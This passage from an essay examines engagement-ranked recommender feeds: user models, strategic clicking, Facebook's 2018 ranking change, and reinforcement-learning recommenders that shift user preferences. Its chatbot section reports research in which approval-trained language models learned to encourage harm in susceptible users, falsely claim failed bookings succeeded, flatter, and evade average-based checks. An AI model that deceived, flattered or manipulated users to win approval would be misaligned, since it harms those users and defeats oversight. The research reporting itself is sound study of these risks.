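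Two cases in their paper show that the effect of a ranking change can reverse after an ordinary test would have ended. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook removed, for a random group of users, some of the terms that lower the ranking of poor-quality posts such as clickbait. After a month these users were more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. Both accounts reached the public through books and leaked documents, and neither gives the size of the later effect.

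In the invented example, the platform and the viewer both lose under B only because it drives her away so soon. If B kept her for more than 219 days, it would bring in more minutes than A. If it kept her all year, the platform would get 18,250 minutes, and she would get 365 instead of 1,095. Their interests would then conflict, and better measurement would only confirm the platform's choice. A company has its own reasons to correct a loss it shares with its users once it finds one, but a conflict of interest continues until the company accepts a cost or somebody imposes one.

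In both versions B is still worth something to her. To explain why people keep using a feed that leaves them worse off, we have to assume a viewer who does not always act on her own judgement.

### One viewer, two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host, wanting to please, refills it. But the host can't tell from the nearly empty bowl whether the guest loved the chips or was hoping the host would take them away.

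Their model splits the viewer into an impulsive self ("system 1") and a reflective self ("system 2"), and takes the reflective self's view of what is good for her. It works as follows:

- While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth *v* to her on average. After each item she stays interested with probability *q*, and otherwise she has had enough for this session.
- Each item costs her *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing.
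- With probability *p*, an item appeals to the impulsive self, who goes straight on to the next one. Only when this does not happen can the reflective self decide to stop.

Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. The averages for a session are:

items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each line, the first term covers the part of the session she wants and the second covers what she watches after she has had enough.

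With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, she watches ten items and gains 10 if nothing is moreish. If half the items are moreish, she watches 11 and gains 9. At 90% she watches 19 and gains 1, and at about 91% she watches 20 and gains nothing. Beyond that point the reflective self expects a visit to leave her worse off, so she stops opening the app. The platform's engagement doubles and then drops abruptly to zero, which is how the model explains people who use a service heavily and then quit "cold turkey".

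Now suppose that none of the items are moreish but they hold her interest for longer, with q = 0.95. She again watches 20 items, but this time she gains 20. Session length rises from 10 items to 20 in both cases, so the platform cannot tell from session length whether it has doubled her benefit or reduced it to zero.

Making content less moreish is not always an improvement either, because moreish items may also be better. If *v* rises with moreishness as 2 + *p*, her benefit peaks at about 14.7, when *p* is 0.68 and she watches around 12 items. Engagement is a good guide to her benefit up to that point, but a platform that keeps pushing for longer sessions will go past it to almost 30 items, where her benefit is again zero.

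Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy. It fails because it assumes that users' behaviour shows what they prefer, the assumption described in the first section. The harm can therefore be explained without a profit motive or a change in users' tastes, which stay fixed in this model.

The model is not based on data, and it assumes the viewer has too much foresight. Her reflective self correctly predicts the downsides of a visit and never opens the app when she expects a net loss, so her average benefit cannot fall below zero. The runner who opens the app for a stretching tutorial, and does not foresee the half hour of clips about eating less, could end up much worse off for having opened it.

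### What the ranking picks and what people say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter in February 2023 to find out how far engagement differs from what users say they want (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order, saying among other things whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

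Across all tweets, people slightly preferred those the ranking selected to the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely the answers vary). For political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 SD. The political tweets the ranking selected expressed much more anger than the chronological ones (0.75 SD) and left readers feeling somewhat worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD). Across the whole feed, the tweets it selected also expressed more hostility towards political opponents (0.24 SD).

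Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. But hostile tweets became rarer mainly because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed based on what people say they want may therefore remove posts that upset them but still show them hostile posts that flatter their side.

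These results support a narrower claim than critics of engagement ranking often make. Across the whole feed, what users engaged with nearly matched what they said they wanted, but the two differed on an emotionally charged subject. The study covers one service at one time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. It does not show that impulse caused the gap, because people may also give survey answers that they wish were true of themselves. The study also did not examine dieting or self-harm.

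### Users who train the feed

Many viewers do more than choose whether to stay. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports a survey of online workers about TikTok, in which nearly 60% said they actively curated their feeds through what they watched or liked. These people are strategic users, meaning they choose what to click partly to influence later recommendations. One respondent liked animal videos and comedy to get away from darker content for a while. Another thought TikTok kept showing a certain kind of video because "I almost always get sucked into watching them".

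Their model shows that this can go wrong even when the platform and its users want exactly the same thing. The platform first shows users some of every type of content during a trial period. It then recommends whichever type it infers they like best, assuming that their behaviour reflects their preferences. In the main example, a majority and a minority both enjoy mainstream videos, and each group also enjoys its own type of video. A minority user who watches mainstream videos risks being mistaken for one of the majority. If she cares enough about her later feed, she will skip mainstream videos that she would have enjoyed.

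Haupt and colleagues add that she will also watch minority videos she dislikes. That does not follow from the ranking rule in their example, which already gives minority content to anyone who has watched nothing from the other two categories. It would follow under a rule that required positive evidence of minority taste. The general result is more secure. When there are two types of user and one type distorts its viewing, each user of that type would do at least as well if the others stopped, because the distortion gives the platform an exaggerated picture of the whole group. In the example, showing everyone mainstream videos would satisfy people almost as well, and nobody would have to pretend.

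*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) describes a model in which users at first benefit from acting strategically. The platform sorts viewers into only three types: horror fans, comedy fans and people who like everything. If a horror fan honestly clicks on the few comedies she enjoys, the platform classes her as someone who likes everything, and half her feed becomes comedy. If she ignores those comedies, her feed is almost all horror. She is then happier and clicks more, so the platform gains as well.

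The problem arises when the platform changes its ranking. Its records suggest that the user dislikes all comedy, but she avoided comedies only because of how the old ranking treated her clicks. In the paper's example, a platform wants to rank toxic content lower and uses its old data to predict what users will do. That prediction is unreliable when users are strategic, so people who have learned to defend themselves against a bad feed can make the feed harder to repair.

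*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) gives field evidence of a related misreading. It reports a large randomised experiment on a temporary campaign that a platform ran to promote a social good. The platform intended the campaign as a message to users, but it also changed what they engaged with, and the recommender learned from this, so the campaign in effect retrained the platform's software. The platform stayed more engaging after the campaign ended. More engagement is not harm in itself, and the paper suggests using such campaigns deliberately to discover interests that a recommender has missed.

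In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people change their behaviour because of what they believe about the algorithm. They built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657 of them. Everyone heard randomly selected songs, so no feedback loop could distort the results. The researchers told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's taste. Before the second five-minute session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, others that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest nothing.

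Participants who thought likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who thought listening time mattered. Those who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not. They also skipped three more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each one, as if sifting through songs to teach the system.

The difference in likes is too large to dismiss, and since the songs were random, it cannot come from the music. It is less clear that people were planning ahead as fully as the theory assumes. If they were, the promise of recommendations should have made them respond more strongly to the information about likes or listening time, but Cen and colleagues found no strong sign of this. Some participants may simply have tried harder because the task was about them. In a survey afterwards, about 47% described strategising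 on real platforms, but the researchers used ChatGPT to classify the answers, and the share varied considerably across its ten runs.

The experiment did not test whether strategising gets people better recommendations. There is particular reason to doubt that it does for harmful content because, in the two-selves model, the reflective self plans the strategy while the impulsive self does much of the watching. Watching is harder to control than liking. Telling participants in the experiment that listening time counted had only a weak effect on how much it varied from song to song. The respondent who gets "sucked into" videos knows how the algorithm works, but their watching still trains it in the wrong direction.

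Clicks also affect other people's feeds, because collaborative filtering predicts one user's taste from another's. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) describes activists who deliberately interact with content they think the platform suppresses, hoping to spread it, and models when such joint efforts work. The recommender treats these clicks as ordinary enthusiasm, whatever the content is.

### Creators adapt too

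Creators track how well their videos perform. If the athlete's clip about tiny meals does better than her training advice, she has a reason to make more such clips, and the next runner will find more of them on the platform.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, model both kinds of adaptation together. Each user and each creator is an arrow of length 1. Users turn towards content they like and away from content they dislike, as in the preference model of Dean and Morgenstern. Creators respond to their audience:

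v_new ∝ v + η × average of (u if the viewer likes the content, −u if not)

Here *v* is the creator's style, *u* is a viewer's taste, and η is how fast creators adapt. The average covers everyone who received that creator's work in the latest round. A creator therefore moves towards fans and away from critics.

The main theorem applies when every creator always has at least a small chance of reaching every user. From almost any starting point, such a system ends with either all users and creators gathered around a single direction or two groups pointing in exactly opposite directions. The proof shows that some finite sequence of recommendations leads to one of these outcomes from almost any starting point. Each step in the sequence has a positive chance of happening, so with unlimited time the whole sequence will happen.

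Lin and colleagues leave open how long "eventually" takes, and it could be very long. With 50 creators, 100 users and mild personalisation (β = 1), the proof's lower bound on the probability of each step is only about 10^−257. Their simulations are better evidence that polarisation can come sooner, but they also rely on assumed rules for how users and creators respond to each other, not on measurements of real people.

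Adding variety to the feed does not prevent this outcome, because every user can still be shown every creator. Restricting each user to the *k* most relevant creators can prevent it. With 50 creators and *k* = 10, five separate groups can persist. But one of those groups could be harmful, such as people who make and watch clips about extreme dieting.

### Facebook's ranking change of 2018

The best-documented case of creators adapting to a ranking began when Facebook promised to do less harm. Fortune (2018) reported that in January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg changed the goal of Facebook's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions". He said that research had found passive viewing to be worse for well-being than contact with other people, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

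*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, describes a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and Facebook feared that people might eventually stop using the service. Its new point system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. Multipliers depended on how the people involved were connected. As the article describes the system, points did not depend on whether a comment was friendly, so one long, angry reply could count as much as 30 likes.

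The change worked by the company's measures. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Publishers and political parties adapted. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". Facebook's researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the team blamed the algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents, but "you use what works", and those attacks drew the most engagement.

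This is an arms race between parties. If they all kept a moderate tone, none would lose reach to the others. Once one attacks, the rest lose reach by holding back, and when all of them attack, the advantage disappears but the feed stays hostile. Many of the users Facebook surveyed in the summer of 2018 said the quality of their feeds had fallen. But they could not reward a moderate party through the ranking, because their angry comments counted in favour of its rival.

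Facebook could reasonably have been unaware of the problem at first, but its later position looked more like a conflict of interest. In spring 2020 the company stopped boosting civic and health posts based on how far it predicted they would spread through chains of reshares, after tests showed that removing the boost reduced false content. When staff proposed extending the change, an internal memo recorded Zuckerberg as saying that Facebook would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the interaction measure.

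The evidence that the ranking caused the hostility is suggestive but not strong. It comes largely from publishers and parties, which had reasons to complain about lost reach, and from company researchers who had no comparison group of parties outside Facebook. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* covers an outside study of American party pages, which found a shift towards the end of 2018 that broadly fits the leaked documents. The researchers said they could not establish the cause without access to the algorithm. The parties' accounts of their own tactics are more convincing because they were unflattering to the parties.

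### "If people click on it, they want it"

Defenders of engagement ranking can argue that people use platforms less without it. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook and Instagram gave some users a largely chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. On Facebook, the chronological feed also raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70%. The standard feeds included terms for quality as well as engagement, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of engagement ranking. Still, people made more use of feeds that followed their behaviour, and critics who attribute all of that use to compulsion need to justify overruling users' choices.

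It is also debatable whether users' reflective preferences should count for more than their behavior. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that they should. But if someone says she wants documentaries and watches football, her viewing record may be a better guide to what she wants than her own account. In the Twitter audit, the feed based on what users said they wanted was in some ways more one-sided than the feed they got.

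But the objection is weaker than it seems. A click shows only that she preferred this clip to the next thing on offer at that moment, not that she preferred this feed to one she never saw. In the two-feed example, she would click just as willingly in feed B. Clicks are even less reliable evidence for strategic users, some of whom press "like" on songs they dislike and skip songs they enjoy. Clicks are much better evidence of which stretching tutorial someone prefers than of whether a person recovering from an eating disorder wants a feed full of tiny meals.

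### "Platforms already aim for the long term"

The other defence, which has a lot of truth in it, is that no sensible company optimises for the minutes users spend today. In 2012 YouTube began ranking by watch time as well as clicks, and reported fewer clicks at first but better retention (the rate at which people keep coming back) in the long run. Participants in the workshop behind *What We Know* generally believed that many quality measures also increase retention. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest added rewards for deeper sessions and for interests beyond a user's established ones, together with signals of negative engagement. These changes improved engagement and retention in its experiments, and several parts of the service now use them.

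Such methods can correct a joint loss like the one in the two-feed example, but only imperfectly, because estimating which ranking weights maximise retention takes many large, long experiments. Studying past records is easier, but it confuses the effect of a feed with differences between the people who use it. A further problem is whether a recommender optimised for results years ahead would do better by changing what its users want.

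A deeper limit is that retention shows only whether a service is better than nothing. In the two-selves model, the viewer keeps coming back while her benefit falls from 10 to 9 to 1, and leaves only when it reaches zero. A platform that tracked only retention would see no change until then. In the version of the two-feed example where B keeps her all year, retention is perfect under both feeds.

Averages can also hide harm to a small number of people. Suppose that B suits 99 viewers in 100, who each watch one more minute a day than they would with A, while the hundredth finds it so distressing that she leaves on the first day. Over a year, the platform gains 36,135 minutes from the 99 and loses at most 10,950 from the one who left, so B wins even on a full year of data. If instead she cannot stop watching what distresses her, she stays, and her minutes count in B's favour too.

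## Does a recommender gain by changing what its users want?

A recommender can get more clicks by getting better at finding items that suit its users, or by changing the users until the items suit them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell drew wide attention to the second way in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He writes that social media algorithms typically maximise the chance of a click, and that the way to do this is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they like. Predictable users click on more of what they see, and Russell thinks that people with extreme political views are more predictable. A blog post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), quotes the passage and calls the claim bold and surprising.

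The argument works only if the system gets credit for later clicks, some recommendations change people in ways that produce more of those clicks, and training identifies those recommendations. Russell's wording omits the first condition. A system that maximises only the chance of a click on the next item gains nothing from making the user more predictable later.

### Two clips ahead

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and reward when its actions affect what happens next. Engineers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. For a recommender, the *state* is what the system knows about the user, such as recent clicks, and an *action* is a recommendation. The *reward* is some measure of engagement, and *transition probabilities* describe how the state changes after each action. Training looks for a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that gives the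 highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. A recommender with γ = 0 is myopic, because it counts only the next reward, while one with γ close to 1 has a long horizon.

A long-horizon recommender can show a video the user is less likely to finish if it changes her tastes so that she finishes more videos later, much as a chess program gives up a pawn now to win a queen later. In an example with invented numbers, the runner has a 50% chance of finishing a stretching tutorial and a 30% chance of finishing a clip about eating less. Tutorials don't change her tastes, but one eating clip, finished or not, makes her curious enough that her chance of finishing the next one rises to 90%.

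| First clip | Second clip | Expected clips finished |
|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | Tutorial | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Tutorial | Eating less | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |
| Eating less | Tutorial | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Eating less | Eating less | 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 |

The myopic recommender shows two tutorials, because each time she is more likely to finish a tutorial (50%) than an eating clip (30%). The long-horizon recommender shows two eating clips if γ is above 0.5, because 0.3 + 0.9γ is then greater than 0.5 + 0.5γ. If her new interest lasts, the advantage of showing eating clips grows. Over 20 clips without discounting, she would finish an average of 17.4 eating clips, compared with 10 tutorials.

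The calculation would be the same if the second subject were chess and the recommender were getting a beginner past a dull first lesson. The recommender has an incentive to change users so that they engage more, whatever they engage with. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Google and YouTube, simulated a case where this incentive led to better recommendations. Watching a high-quality item made a simulated session last longer, and watching any topic tended to increase the user's interest in it. The best long-horizon method produced 9.7% more engagement than random choice, compared with 4.5% for the myopic methods, and it recommended better items. But the simulation made users' satisfaction depend entirely on quality. If alarming items had lengthened sessions instead, the same algorithm would have gained by increasing users'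 interest in those.

### Incentives that training can reveal

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that removing the problem by keeping a recommender myopic is harder than it sounds. The paper uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that a learning system causes in its own input data. A news recommender can cause one by changing its readers' interests or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. If inflammatory stories put off moderate readers, the system's predictions improve even if no reader's interests change.

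Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve the system's results, and "hidden" if the system learns as though that incentive did not exist. Myopic training, which counts only immediate reward (γ = 0), is supposed to hide the incentive to change users. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a small game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next one by 1, so always defecting gives −0.5 per step, compared with 0 for always cooperating. A learner with γ = 0 should defect, and simple myopic learners did.

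The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner in parallel and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of these learners ended up cooperating. Copies that happened to cooperate scored better and spread, though none of them planned ahead. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made this more common. Q-learning, a myopic algorithm that estimates the value of each action, failed even without selection between copies. It kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its last action, so it mostly experienced cooperation just after having cooperated, when rewards were higher.

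In a simulated news service, population-based training made predictions more accurate and changed readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. Readers' interests would have drifted somewhat under any recommender, because the simulation increased their interest in whatever topic the system put at the top. Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating learners between separate environments, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This largely worked in the game but not in the news service.

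Ordinary product testing resembles this kind of selection. A company that tries several myopic rankers for a few weeks and keeps the one with the best retention is selecting on later results, including any caused by changes in users. It compares far fewer versions than an automated method does, so the selection pressure is probably much weaker. Krueger and colleagues did not test this case.

### Tampering with simulated voters

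Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define Russell's worry formally. They draw the recommendation problem as a causal diagram, in which one path runs from a recommendation to the user's interests, then to later behaviour, and then to reward. User tampering is "learnable" if the system can influence those interests and doing so raises its expected reward. A system "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations could not change users.

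The second definition gives a clear way to test Russell's claim, which is to look for recommendations that can be explained only by how they change the user. Extreme posts that attract clicks immediately would fill the feed in both worlds, so their presence alone is not evidence of tampering.

Kasirzadeh and Evans produced this pattern in a simulation. A recommender shows each user 30 political posts, choosing each one from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user has a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. Seeing posts from the opposing side makes users more likely to click posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance. This rule draws on studies of social media in which people became more polarised after seeing opposing views.

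The researchers trained a Q-learning system on five such users. In the first quarter of a session with a left-wing user, it showed mostly left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed what kind of user it was serving. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked, and in the second half it switched to left-wing posts. For right-wing users, left and right were swapped. The centrist user, whom no post could polarise, received centrist posts. The system went through the same phases with users it had not been trained on.

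The recommender loses 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 expected clicks by showing the strong-left user eight right-wing posts instead of left-wing ones. If those posts raise the user's chance of clicking left-wing posts to the 75% limit, the next 15 left-wing posts bring 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 extra expected clicks, more than making up for the loss.

However, the simulated user can't leave, whereas a real person who saw that many unwelcome posts in a row might close the app before the recommender benefited from showing them. Kasirzadeh and Evans also found that a crude alternative earned similar rewards by showing random posts for the first third of the session and then sticking with the source that had done best. They find this more concerning, because training kept producing policies that tampered when another policy would have earned about as much reward. It could equally mean that preventing tampering would barely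 reduce a platform's rewards. The comparison doesn't settle this, because about a third of the random posts came from the opposing side and so polarised users by accident.

### Putting a price on changing people

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, a paper Russell co-wrote, propose predicting how a recommender would change its users before anyone deploys it. Their method has four steps:

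1. **Learn how users change.** A neural network reads records of what past recommenders showed and what users chose. It estimates each user's current preferences, and training adjusts it until those estimates predict the next choice well.
2. **Simulate the new recommender.** The network stands in for the user. Each simulated choice joins the history and affects the next estimate of the user's preferences.
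3. **Define acceptable change.** The paper uses two baselines, which it calls "safe shifts". One is the user's initial preferences, and the other is the preferences the user would develop if recommendations were random.
4. **Penalise departures.** Training rewards the recommender for items that also score well under the two baselines.

If *x* is the item the user chooses at step *t*, the new reward is

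u_t · x + u_0 · x + u_t^random · x

where u_t stands for the user's actual preferences at that step, u_0 for the initial ones, and u_t^random for those under random recommendations. An item earns the full reward only if the user would have valued it without the recommender's influence as well as with it.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. Users whose preferences point in certain directions choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. This builds Russell's incentive into the simulation. The table gives the average totals when the researchers trained and scored each recommender using the true rules of user behaviour.

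| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but what users ended up choosing had about zero value when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty largely prevented this. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but engagement was 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-horizon system, a drop few companies would consider slight. It was only about 8% lower than with the ordinary myopic system.

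A real platform does not know the true rules of its users' behaviour, so the researchers repeated the test with rules the network had learned from 7,500 recorded sequences. Penalised training still worked. Its true sum was 15.52, compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised system. The learned model ranked the two correctly but estimated the unpenalised system's sum at 7.17, more than twice its true value. A platform relying on such a model could underestimate how much its recommender would change what users want.

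Choosing the baseline may be harder than making the prediction. A random feed is biased towards whatever creators have uploaded, so if the library is full of dieting clips, the feed would contain many of them. The penalty also discourages good changes, such as learning to enjoy chess. If a user arrives with a strong interest in extreme dieting, the initial-preferences term rewards the system for continuing to serve it.

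*Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes a related approach but sets limits instead of a penalty. It compares a person's expected preferences under a proposed system with those under a baseline system. The total difference must stay within a budget, B, and no single step may exceed a maximum, δ_max. According to the paper, the right baseline depends on culture and a person's stage of development. Neither method determines whether to count people's preferences from before or after a change.

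### Drift as a side effect

In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the myopic recommender had no incentive to change users, but it pushed them in the same direction as the long-horizon one, only less strongly. If the runner's chance of finishing a first eating clip were 60% instead of 30%, the myopic recommender would show it because 60% is higher than 50%, and her interest in eating less would grow exactly as before. This change would be a side effect of the recommender's choice, as in the self-reinforcing loops of matrix factorisation.

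Making a system myopic therefore removes an incentive to change users but does not stop the change. Drift in a real feed is also weak evidence for Russell's argument, because a system without that incentive can produce it too.

A feed can change even if the user's preferences stay the same. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* explains that a temporary campaign can have a lasting effect by revealing an existing interest that the recommender had underestimated. In the logs, this could look like a new taste. Telling the two apart requires a measure of what people want that does not depend on what the feed offers them.

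### What deployed recommenders optimise

YouTube's published systems fit the argument only partly. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes one that used reinforcement learning to select candidate videos. It was one of many candidate selectors, and a separate model did the final ranking. Each recommendation got credit for user activity, such as watching, over the following 4 to 10 hours. That is long enough to reward a video that starts an evening of viewing, but too short to reward a change of taste that increases viewing a month later.

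The method also limited how far ahead the system could plan. It learned from records of what older recommenders had shown, so it had to correct for the difference between their choices and its own. The standard correction multiplies each example by the ratio

probability that the new policy makes this choice / probability that the old policy made it

For a sequence of choices, the ratios multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely to make each of ten choices, the sequence gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a few unusual sessions can dominate training. Chen and colleagues therefore corrected only for the current choice. Their system could learn that a video tended to come before long viewing under the old recommenders, but it could not reliably evaluate a long sequence of its own choices. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*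 (2026) instead corrects across several steps to optimise whole sessions, still using only recorded data.

Chen and colleagues report that one improvement raised viewing time by 0.85%. This doesn't measure the effect of looking ahead, because both groups in each experiment used the same reward. Ie and colleagues tested that effect more directly. YouTube's ranker at the time scored videos by predicted immediate engagement. For a small share of users, the researchers replaced this with an estimate that also included engagement over later visits, up to an undisclosed number of days. Over three weeks, these users had more engagement time per session. The experiment didn't measure preferences, so the gain could have come from better recommendations, changes in users' preferences, or both. Both papers describe YouTube as it was in 2018 and 2019, and it may work differently now.

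The closest match to Russell's argument is a recommender from Kuaishou, the Chinese short-video company. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, 2023) describes training it to minimise the total time between a user's sessions, with no fixed time horizon. This training rewards anything that brings users back sooner, including a new habit or a stronger interest. Kuaishou launched the system fully in its app and reports lasting gains in retention and daily users.

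Such a system may still fail to learn that it gains by changing what its users want. Cai notes that users return after many interactions, so it is hard to attribute a return to any one video. Pinterest's *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes the same difficulty with visits to saved content. People may come back days or weeks later, perhaps because of a notification or a new purpose. An effect that works through slowly changing tastes would be even harder to isolate, although a service with hundreds of millions of users can detect very small average effects.

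A recommender that uses reinforcement learning does not necessarily plan far ahead. The learned reward in the *OneRec Technical Report*, for example, does not depend on return visits. A system can also reward changes in users without planning far ahead. Pinterest's rewards for adopting uses beyond a person's established interests are an explicit incentive to change what people come for, though probably a benign one.

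Some deployed recommenders get credit for what users do much later, and changing users can plausibly increase that credit. But there is no evidence that any of them has learned to change users for this reason. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition suggests a test, but it is difficult to run on a real platform because nobody can retrain the system in a world where people do not change.

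### Chatbots trained on approval

A similar incentive arises when companies train chatbots on their users' reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this by further training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and provided the feedback. Each round of training made replies that earned a thumbs up more likely and those that earned a thumbs down less likely, and then a new set of conversations began.

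Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. In therapy-style chats, where users wanted support for a harmful impulse, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence. When a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded. It left out the dangers of risky actions when users asked for advice, and agreed with even the most extreme political opinions. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also became more harmful.

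In a further experiment, only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the descriptions did not call the users gullible. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored about the same as before training. A check based on average behaviour would have missed the problem. Average engagement on a recommender platform can similarly hide serious effects on one viewer in a hundred.

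The attempted remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in therapy chats but improved the model's results on standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from training stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

These results support a somewhat different worry from Russell's. Each therapy chat had only one exchange, so the model could not gain by changing what the user would want later. It exploited a weakness the user already had. The advice chats come closer to Russell's argument because they had two exchanges. A user who took the harmful action and enjoyed it might rate the second reply more highly. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly,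 which they attribute to unstable training. The therapy chats show that a model can target susceptible people without a long horizon or a change in preferences. A myopic recommender could do the same, since it already tailors its choices to each user's record.

The experiments used no real users, and the researchers designed the simulated ones to reward harm. Williams and colleagues reply that the problem could arise even if only a small minority of real people behaved this way. A recommender also has less freedom than a chatbot, because it usually chooses from existing items instead of writing a new one for each person.

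*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with real people in the US, the UK and India on public policy, finance and health. In some of them, participants' decisions had real stakes. The paper separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. This distinction is useful for recommenders too, because a system can change people without using any recognisable tactic.

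*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports evidence from real feedback on commercial chat models. Its developers built models to predict whether users would continue a conversation or give a thumbs up. These predictions agreed well with their main measure of quality, but the developers concluded that optimising the predictions directly was unsafe. Users often gave a thumbs up at the end of a chat, when thanks and flattery are common, so a chatbot could raise its score by flattering people. Users also tended to give the thumbs up to the final answer rather than to a useful clarifying question, which favoured long replies over questions. After a failed experiment, the developers kept the predictions only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies. This reduces the training pressure towards gaming users' approval, but approval still influences which replies the chatbot learns from.

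## Do people's habits and opinions change under an algorithmic feed?

Incentives to change users matter only if feeds can change people, which could happen in at least four ways. The runner might become more likely to click on clips about eating less. She might follow the athlete who makes them, and then see the athlete's posts without any recommendation. She might start posting about her own small meals. Or she might come to believe that eating so little is healthy. Each can happen without the others. People follow accounts they disagree with and post things they don't fully mean, and someone may watch more of a subject only because the feed offers more of it.

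Most of the large experiments are about politics, partly because it would be unethical to show people self-harm or extremist material to see whether it changes them. The experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about what happens to the runner.

### Familiarity, habit and applause

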